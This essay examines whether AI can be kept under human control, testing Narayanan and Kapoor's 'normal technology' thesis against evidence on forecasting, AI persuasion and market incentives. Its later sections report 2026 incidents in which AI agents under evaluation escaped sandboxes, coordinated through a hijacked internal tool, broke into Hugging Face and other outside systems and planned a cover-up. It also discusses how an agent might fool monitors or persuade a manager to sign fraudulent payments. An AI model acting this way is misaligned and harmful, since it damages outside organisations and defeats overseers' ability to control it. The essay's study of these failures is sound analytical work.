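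The example also assumes that the agent's wrong payments are honest mistakes. An agent that was trying to steal would look for wrong payments that the monitor misses, and if it found a way to make them, all its wrong payments would pass. It is reasonable to assume that safeguards fail independently when errors are accidental and the safeguards are different enough, but not when an adversary is looking for ways past them. Whether an AI system could be that kind of adversary depends largely on how its abilities compare with those of the people who check it.

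### The ceiling on capability

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about control on the condition that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use it. They add that it would especially help if fears of superhuman persuasion turned out to be unfounded.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for this ceiling starts from people's power to change their environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. AI is another tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI system is more intelligent than those people.

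Taken literally, this comparison is almost bound to favour people, because a person with an AI system can do as well as the system by following its advice. But following the advice doesn't help a manager decide whether it is honest. To show that people can control AI, Narayanan and Kapoor need the stronger claim that trained people can perform about as well as AI without deferring to it.

"AI as Normal Technology" defends this claim by considering where extra computing ability makes a large difference. It does so in chess, which rewards fast and lengthy calculation. In the few real tasks that resemble chess in this way, such as running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

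In many other tasks, they expect *irreducible error* to hold AI back. This is the error that remains however good the forecaster is, because the outcome is partly a matter of chance. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

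*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, a perfect forecaster would expect a score of 0.21, and someone who said 60% would expect 0.22. If trained people are already this close to the limit, a more capable AI could score only slightly better.

However, *p* depends on the available information. An election that looks like a coin toss to someone without polls may be close to certain for someone who has them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but argue that forecasting doesn't take much calculation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the data. That seems plausible when there is little data, but less clear when the relevant data would take a team weeks to read.

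The AI Futures Project points to past improvements in forecasting and also denies that there is a single human level. The best person in a village of 100 is no match for the best in a city of a million, who is no match for the best in the world.

The AI Futures Project also thinks that the objections to "intelligence" prove too much. It cites a half-serious paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume and the comparison is therefore supposedly meaningless. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a person, and the difficulties arise only in close cases. This is a good answer to the charge that superintelligence is incoherent, but it doesn't show how much better a superintelligent system would be at any particular task. The AI Futures Project concedes that human forecasting may be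 fairly near its theoretical maximum.

### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the ceiling with two predictions, which make it easier to test than most of their thesis. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools.

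On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants had to forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. They scored points for being close to the right answer, and more for staying close longer.

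Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that most AI forecasters consist of a general-purpose model and a program that leads it through a long research process. When the blog's author tried one on a question about the common cold, it read 16 websites in the first two minutes and gave him a probability after five.

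The Cup result only partly meets the prediction as worded. AI outperformed the human entrants, but they were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The questions ranged well beyond geopolitics and had a horizon of only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, compares such results to exhibition matches. Luck could also have played a large part in a single contest.

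Another Metaculus tournament comes closer to the prediction's wording because it includes a team of professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is practically a tie, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. Four of the professionals did better than every individual bot.

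The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* is also consistent with the prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. In a 2015 study, they could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Matching them is a considerable achievement, but so far AI has not meaningfully outperformed them.

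The prediction has therefore held so far, but it may soon fail. The professionals' lead over the bots fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. We would expect a tie if both teams had reached the limit of what anyone can forecast, or if AI were in the middle of overtaking people. A few more seasons should help settle which is happening, because the bots' score should stay near zero if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and keep rising if the AI Futures Project is right.

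Leading human forecasters already use AI for research, so a tie between people and bots is partly a tie between two ways of using AI. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people's abilities will grow with their tools. But AI's main advantage seems to be the amount it can read, which is less favorable to their position. Telling the Future describes an agent that interpreted Ethiopian election results from official documents in Amharic, and its author estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

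AI also seems weaker at the kind of forecasting that matters most for control. An agent trying to get around its overseers would have to make conditional forecasts, predicting how they would react if it took each action open to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year before, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts consulted by the blog's author think AI still trails the best superforecasters on conditional questions. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has no obvious motive to play down AI's abilities.

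### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Persuasion matters for control because many controls depend on a person's decision. If payment software requires a manager's signature above $5,000, an agent that can persuade the manager to sign doesn't need to bypass the software.

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told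 them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI systems beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
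| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours in total, half of it with a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and earned bonuses based on how they did relative to the AI. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1 (calculated slightly differently from the table's other figures), but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

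The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more such claims changed minds more. Whether the claims were true mattered much less, and participants could hardly tell the true ones from the false.

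The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

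The experiments fit some parts of the prediction's wording better than others. The humans were trained, at least by the standards of debating and canvassing, and the AI outperformed them by a meaningful margin on the day, if not months later. But the first three experiments measured opinions, and the prediction is about actions. Giving away a few pence is an action, but it hardly goes against a person's self-interest. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders had to type everything and lacked even the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor allow human forecasters.

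In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor discounted an evaluation in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. That objection is even stronger for £1. They raised it before anyone had these results, so nobody can fairly accuse them of changing their standards to fit the results. But their prediction hasn't been refuted mainly because nobody has really tested it, and it would be hard to justify an experiment in which researchers tried to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

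In any case, the prediction about self-interest is too narrow to support their argument about control. A manager who signs a fraudulent payment thinks the invoice is genuine, so she doesn't think she is acting against her own interests. To get her signature, the agent only has to change her mind about a question of fact by writing a stream of plausible claims, which is close to what the AI systems did better than champion debaters. She is probably harder to persuade than a survey participant, because she is responsible for the money and can phone the supplier. Still, AI could be dangerously good at this sort of persuasion even if the prediction is right.

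The result also weakens the reasoning behind the ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor think humans' slower speed doesn't matter for most tasks, and they chose persuasion as an example of a task unlike chess. But AI's advantage in persuasion appears to come from speed, at least in text conversations. They might call this a minor human limitation, since they admit they are unsure how much to allow for limits such as a persuader's patience, but a deployer has to deal with the AI's advantage whatever its source.

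A deployer could make an agent less persuasive with another outside control, by limiting how much and how quickly it may write to the person who checks its work. In the experiments, such limits made AI about as persuasive as expert humans. But expert humans are still fairly persuasive. The coached debaters moved opinion by almost ten points compared with the control group. A short form for requesting a signature, with fields the manager can check against other records, might be safer than any conversation.

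### Criminals and intelligence services

The AI Futures Project has a more general objection that would apply even if every human overseer were immune to persuasion. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing you do to your computer will stop Mossad if it wants your data.

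Ordinary cybersecurity depends on assumptions that usually hold. The defender knows for certain that some of its tools, such as the spam filter, aren't controlled by the attacker. Attackers spend far less on any one target than a state could. And even a hacker who gets away for a while can't permanently escape the legal system or overturn it. A hostile superintelligence might break all of these assumptions. Intelligence agencies can't rely on them either, so besides securing their computers, they try to make sure their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project compares these staff checks to alignment. In its view, Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal is like using a secure web connection against Mossad, when it would be wiser not to give Mossad a reason to attack.

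The analogy applies only to AI systems that are both hostile and highly capable. The AI Futures Project considers control invaluable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In the more hopeful ending of the AI 2027 scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not answered the analogy directly. In the guide, they decline to respond point by point because they expect the two sides would talk past each other. They do have a general answer, which is that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. In the payments example, an agent that became ten times better at reasoning still could not sign for the manager or change the bank's rules. Mossad is formidable because it has not only clever people but also money, staff and legal cover, which an AI system does not get just by becoming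 cleverer.

This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence automatically turns into power, but it is less convincing as a reply to the analogy. Spies usually get into a building by finding a guard who will let them in or a lock that doesn't work, not by improving themselves. A limit outside the system is only as strong as the people and software that maintain it. The persuasion experiments give some reason to worry about the people, and the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes give reason to worry about the software.

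A capable adversary also makes safeguards less independent. The cap, the monitor and the manager's signature might normally fail for unrelated reasons, but an agent looking for a way past all three could cause them to fail together. The company can make this harder by using safeguards that have little in common and by leaving some of them to other organisations, such as the bank's fraud department, which the agent can't observe or contact. Still, nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to get past a well-designed set of such safeguards.

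Intelligence agencies vet their employees, but they also apply least privilege by restricting each employee to the secrets that his or her work requires. This restriction works even when nobody knows who the spy is. A traitor can still do damage, but mostly to the secrets within reach. The agencies' practice therefore supports both sides, because they try to hire loyal people and also limit what a disloyal one could do. How much the same limits protect against AI depends on how narrow deployers are willing to keep each agent's access, even though wider access would usually make the agent more useful.

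## Checking whether slow adoption, markets and regulators will enforce control

A company can have good controls available and not use them. Least privilege, monitoring and circuit breakers can take up staff time, slow an agent down or stop it from doing some of the work the company wanted it for. Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument therefore depends on companies applying these controls even when a competitor manages without them.

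"AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives three reasons to expect that AI will be kept under control. Organisations adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences, which gives them time to find faults. Poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so most firms will want control out of self-interest. Where that motive is too weak, the regulators of particular sectors, such as medicine or transport, can require it. These reasons partly depend on one another. Regulators work slowly, so they need the time that slow adoption provides, and they can supervise an industry more easily if most firms in it already behave well.

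### When control pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a certain accident from 5% to 1%. The accident would do $100 million of damage, so the safeguard prevents $4 million of expected damage a year, twice what it costs. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would buy it. But if the firm had to pay for only a quarter of the damage and the rest fell on strangers, the safeguard would save it just $1 million a year, and a firm that looked only at its own accounts would not buy it.

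In general, such a firm buys a safeguard if

*k* < *s* × *d* × *H*,

where *k* is the cost of the safeguard, *d* is the reduction in the probability of the accident, *H* is the harm the accident would do and *s* is the share of that harm the firm would bear. For everyone taken together, the safeguard is worth buying whenever *k* is less than *d* × *H*. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about markets is therefore mainly a claim that *s* is usually high. That is plausible when the customer suffers from the error and knows who made it. If an AI bookkeeper keeps paying the wrong suppliers, its maker will lose the account.

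A firm bears only a small share of the harm it causes when the harm falls on outsiders, when nobody can trace it, or when it exceeds everything the firm owns. A firm worth $50 billion that does $1 trillion of damage can lose at most 5% of that amount. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a careless company might be so big that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, since it could take civilisation down with it. They propose preventing such concentrations of power, which is sensible but doesn't give a company that is already that big any more reason to be careful.

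Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common. Their examples include American steamboats in the 19th century, mines and meatpacking plants in the 19th and early 20th, and garment factories and aviation in the early 20th. Companies in these industries could make others bear the cost of poor safety, and customers and workers had trouble judging how safe a product or workplace was. They say the races went away once regulation made the companies bear those costs. This is good evidence that regulation can raise *s*, but it fits poorly with their prediction that market forces will be the main reason people keep control of AI, because market forces had failed to stop these races before regulation did.

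The same problem appeared on a small scale in July 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. There is little sign that users punished the company for its plainly poor control of Grok, though Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a chatbot's insults aren't a highly consequential error.

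### How slow adoption is

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption comes mostly from uses of AI in which errors can seriously harm people. They compiled about 50 applications that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Safety is a major reason for the delay, because it is hard to anticipate every situation in which a complex model will be used. Regulators also often enforce caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could expand road tests only a little at a time.

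Some of the obstacles aren't about safety. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices around production lines. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a visible effect on productivity. Narayanan gives a more recent example in slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasts now show radiology growing for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI.

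Chatbots have spread much faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual figures exaggerate their importance. According to one study, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study's estimate of the gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each of these figures is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate in effect relies on AI making an hour of assisted work 25% more productive. Even if that is right, output per hour would have risen by less than 1%.

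The AI Futures Project replies that this describes the most cautious adopters, but the most aggressive ones determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help write code, and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. All these figures date from 2025 or earlier and very likely understate current use. But most of them measure how many people use AI at all or regularly, not how much of their work it does. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same weakness in the 40% figure, so the surveys do little to refute their view of the economy.

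The surveys matter more for safety. When a hospital buys a tool for predicting sepsis, its medical director holds meetings, technicians connect the tool to the hospital's systems and doctors attend training. Each step gives someone a chance to notice a fault. A doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT skips all of them, and according to the AI Futures Project, people often use AI this way against their employer's policy. Slow adoption helps with control only if someone uses the time to look for problems, and in informal use that may be nobody's job.

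Still, the doctor decides what to do with ChatGPT's answer. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the chatbot has capability but little power, so this informal use isn't a clear counterexample to their claim that people will withhold power from AI. A better counterexample would be an organisation that quickly gives capable AI agents access to computers and lets them work with little supervision.

AI companies themselves are the obvious candidates for fast adoption. The AI Futures Project expects them to adopt new systems almost immediately, because they are skilled at using AI, aren't closely supervised by regulators and face no particular obstacles. In its scenario, AI companies, governments and armed forces account for most of AI's importance, so a 20-year delay in hospitals would matter little. Narayanan and Kapoor could say in 2025 that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when organisations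 deploy it, and that fast adoption inside an AI company therefore isn't especially dangerous. Much of their argument about diffusion depends on this claim.

A single company can also run a very large number of agents. About 1,200 took part in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance per day of trying to get around a restriction, the chance that at least one would try on a given day would be 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. The expected number of attempts would be the same if 1,200 small firms ran one agent each, but a trick that one agent discovered would probably stay in its firm. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Tricks can spread this way without organisations changing how they work, which is the step that makes ordinary diffusion slow.

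### Cars, aircraft and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars, as they stood in April 2025, to show that markets can reward safety. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and expanded cautiously. It had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse record and was about to shut down. Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit, whose safety culture was notoriously lax. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers to test its products, faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much Tesla's attitude to safety would hurt the company.

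Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the companies' safety practices helped cause their success or failure. Four companies alone can't establish this, particularly when the outcome for Tesla was still unclear. Of the other three, only Waymo had survived. If safety had nothing to do with survival, the survivor would still have had a one in three chance of being the safest. A third factor could also explain both safety and success, since a company with better engineers or more patient investors will probably have safer cars and a better business.

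"AI as Normal Technology" has a better argument than the correlation between safety and success, because it can explain how poor safety harmed Cruise. Regulators revoked Cruise's licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind Waymo. But that makes the example stronger evidence about regulators than about markets. The essay says that regulation played a "small but helpful role" in the industry, but also that the constant threat of losing a licence kept companies in check. Regulation's role doesn't seem small if losing a licence could help end one of the leading companies.

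Aviation fits the same pattern. Companies that bring AI into aircraft have to meet existing safety standards, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this is mainly because regulators can penalise those that don't. Regulators already had standards, inspectors and the power to punish, so they didn't have to invent a new system for AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses social media as its example of what happens when market and regulatory pressure is weak. It accepts that the companies have arguably put too little emphasis on safety in the algorithms that choose what users see. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, market forces were arguably too weak to prevent harm, and regulators were slow to act. The paper gives two explanations for the difference between social media and cars. A crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty vehicle and damages the company's reputation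 at once, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm a social media feed does. Society has also had over a century to develop standards for transport, and in the early decades of the car, people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim about markets and regulators much weaker than it first appears. To apply the claim to a new use of AI, we have to know whether outsiders can trace the harm, whether standards exist and whether somebody has the authority to enforce them. The incidents of 2026 provide some of this information for AI agents.

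### Agents that reached outside systems

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, have assembled the sequence of events, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access | Shut nothing down |
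| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which researchers linked to agents using an internal tool as a message board | Staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed that the same tool was compromised at administrator level | Made partial repairs, then resumed the evaluation on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Left its research models running |
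| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Had not yet confirmed that its models were responsible |
| 19–29 July | A further alert led OpenAI to confirm its models' involvement on 20 July | Shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training and inference on 25 July, and found a last copy still running on 29 July |

OpenAI's monitoring therefore worked, at least in part. It raised alerts 13 days and five days before the attack began, and each time people at the company let the evaluation continue. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to hold OpenAI responsible, so they present this as a series of bad decisions. Staff who saw one agent using a message board in May may have had less reason for alarm than the table suggests. But the decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that the message board was part of a larger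 breach.

NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion itself and suspected that an AI agent had acted on its own, but did not learn where the agent came from until the following week. By then it had already gone to the FBI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

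Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. According to The Dossier's *The New 'Rogue AI' Panic Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny*, a newsletter article hostile to the idea that AI systems are escaping, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 interactions in which its models could have reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. In three of them, or about one in 47,000, a model attacked an outside organisation's real systems. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left the internet accessible. The article blames the same contractor, a testing firm called Irregular, for these three cases, a similar one at Meta and one at OpenAI in August. A spokesperson for Irregular said the incidents did not involve a sandbox escape or any sophisticated attack.

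Other cases came to light because outsiders found them. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, from September 2026, counts four companies that Anthropic's agents had hacked. It also reports that OpenAI had to acknowledge, after Reuters broke the story, that its agents had hacked a German wiki. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents had reached RubyGems, an important code repository for software developers. The researchers who uncovered this said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI insisted their actions were "benign". Independent researchers alleged attacks on more than two dozen sites in all, many of which OpenAI had not confirmed.

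All these agents were being tested, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well ordinary businesses control agents they have bought. They are relevant, though, to whether outsiders can trace the harm agents do. A break-in leaves evidence, which makes it easier to study than the effects of a social media feed. But someone who discovers a break-in on a server may not know whose agent was responsible, and the company that ran the agent has the best records. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to confirm the source of the attack, and Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own logs. If Anthropic hadn't looked, or hadn't disclosed what it found, its reputation might never have suffered.

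It isn't clear that the companies suffered much anyway. Several sceptics thought they were benefiting from the publicity. The Dossier quotes Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the security firm Ledger, who called the news coverage "marketing theatre" and argued that having a model go rogue had become a sign that a company was still at the frontier. Marcus, in *Three reactions to Anthropics’s latest apologia*, repeats a joke from someone at another software firm about an AI company that hears of OpenAI's breach and rushes to find one of its own. Unlike a car maker, which gains nothing from a reputation for crashes, an AI company might benefit from a reputation for models that can hack, at least until the damage becomes serious.

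### Missing safeguards or inadequate ones

Many security specialists think the companies failed to take ordinary precautions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. She thinks talk of autonomous models benefits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products sound powerful. Thallam's *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) likewise attributes the recent failures to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented.

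This explanation fits the incidents at Anthropic and Meta well. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" had given its model internet access. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, also blames human error, but he faults Anthropic, which he says should have checked its sandboxes, rather than a contractor. The disagreement matters for accountability because a company that outsources its tests can try to blame the contractor when they go wrong. If The Dossier is right that three competitors relied on one contractor, a mistake by that contractor could defeat the safeguards of all three.

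The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Rogoff's *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* points out that OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. A company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, although it can add other barriers in case one fails. The agents also behaved in ways that an ordinary test environment isn't built for. They divided up the work and shared their discoveries, and *The Nation* reports that they planned to cover up what they had done.

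OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see the full extent of what the models could do, and Rogoff explains that the sandbox was supposed to protect the outside world instead. The evaluation was therefore a fairly direct test of control without alignment, and control failed. However, it tested only the controls OpenAI used, which may have been far from the best available.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two explanations. They say that known control methods, which OpenAI did not use, would have prevented the incident, as would existing norms of organisational governance, but they don't regard control as a solved problem. Their position is more convincing than the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. That claim may be true, but because OpenAI didn't use good controls, the incident is also not evidence that they would have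 worked.

The independent investigation doesn't settle it either. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examine what the agents had done. As Nguyen and colleagues note, METR says in its report that it did not cover how effective the safeguards were, how far the security breach extended, or how well OpenAI had investigated the problem and planned to fix it. This is the information most needed to choose between the explanations. Nguyen and colleagues are not entirely disinterested. Their fuller report comes from Princeton, where Narayanan and Kapoor work, and they cite with approval the argument on Narayanan and Kapoor's website that AI safety is not a property of models.

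The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary includes the phrase "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that are to be expected in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, even when the people running them are reasonably competent. The attack may have been an accident of this kind. If so, more careful managers might reduce the number of such incidents without ending them, and limiting how far the damage could spread would matter more than finding who made the mistake.

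Each explanation weakens a different part of the normal technology thesis. If ordinary safeguards would have been enough, control is feasible, but some of the richest and most technically skilled companies in the world didn't use them. Defending the thesis by blaming the companies therefore weakens its claim that companies will choose to control AI. If ordinary safeguards were inadequate, the companies look less negligent, but control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor originally said.

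Whether the agents had anything like intentions is much less important here, because Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion either way. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors have long been sceptical of predictions of technological catastrophe, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware.

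### Risk before deployment

TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* applies Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risk arises at deployment to Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. It says the dangers Anthropic described came from the company's controlled experiments, not from real-world use. A few months later, several AI companies disclosed that such experiments had not been well controlled and had led to real break-ins at other organisations.

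Narayanan and Kapoor could save the claim by defining deployment more broadly. To the rest of the world, an agent that can reach the internet is already in use, whatever its developer calls it. The claim would then be that risk arises wherever an AI system has power, which fits their distinction between capability and power well. But this version no longer supports their argument from slow adoption, because a developer can give an agent that kind of power during training or as soon as training ends, before any hospital or bank buys it.

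Markets also give developers little motive to enforce control at this stage. The model mainly responsible for the attack was internal, so OpenAI had no customers to disappoint. Stopping the evaluation would have delayed OpenAI's work, while most of the immediate harm fell on Hugging Face, so *k* was high and *s* was low in the earlier calculation.

Competition makes this worse. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) argues that AI developers are responding rationally to a system that rewards progress now and defers the consequences. Each believes that if it doesn't build a powerful model, someone else will. Rogoff sees a similar race between the United States and China, in which safety has become an afterthought. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in 2025 that the rhetoric of a US–China race was strongly focused on developing models, but they worried more about a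 rush to put AI to use, and they saw no sign of such a rush. If developing models can itself harm outsiders, they have less reason to be relaxed about a race to develop them.

It is also unclear which sector's regulator could have stopped the evaluation. Transport regulators license self-driving cars and the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, but a company's internal test of its AI model's hacking skills doesn't fall within any such sector. According to Persuasion, Anthropic notified no regulator before it built Mythos, and no independent body evaluated the model. The April 2025 essay said that regulators were right to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. That approach leaves a gap in the oversight of testing inside AI companies, where these incidents happened.

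In response, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also say they underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be much better at some tasks than at others, which led them to underestimate how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Because of jaggedness, slow adoption by offices wouldn't necessarily protect them, since an AI system that is too unreliable for most offices to use may still be very good at breaking into their computers.

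### Reactions by companies and governments

Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat encouraged by the public reaction that followed, which they think was fierce even though the harm was relatively small. They credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies. If society reacts strongly to small incidents, companies may correct their behaviour before there is a large one. But they say it is still an open question whether the reaction will change what companies do, and they call this a test of how useful their framework is.

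The companies have taken some steps. OpenAI eventually stopped the models involved, and The Indian Express reports that in September it disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a new system for disclosing them. OpenAI also warned that AI development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for slower development of increasingly powerful systems. These calls suggest that the companies take the risk seriously, or want others to think so. They also suggest that market forces are not enough, because a company that found it profitable to slow down and improve its controls could do so without asking its competitors to join in.

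Less encouragingly, Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If employees conclude that raising such alarms could get them fired, the company will lose one of its easiest ways to learn that its controls are failing. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 recommendations included whistleblower protection and a duty to report adverse events.

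Public authorities mostly acted after the attack. According to Nguyen and colleagues, by November 2026 a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a coalition of state attorneys general had opened inquiries into it. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were investigating separately. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy, and Alabama and Montana treated the incident as a data breach. The authorities therefore had some existing law to work with, as one would expect if AI is a normal technology. But these investigations began after the break-in, whereas a self-driving car company must keep its licence to operate at all.

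Nguyen and colleagues worry that these inquiries will spend too long on why the models behaved as they did. They argue that investigators should start with the decisions of the people who set the agents' goals and limits, because treating the agents as independent culprits would help OpenAI defend itself. They seem right about responsibility, since OpenAI can be to blame for continuing the evaluation even if the agents' behaviour was also a failure of alignment. But investigators can't ignore the models, because what a company should have done depends partly on what it could have expected its agents to do.

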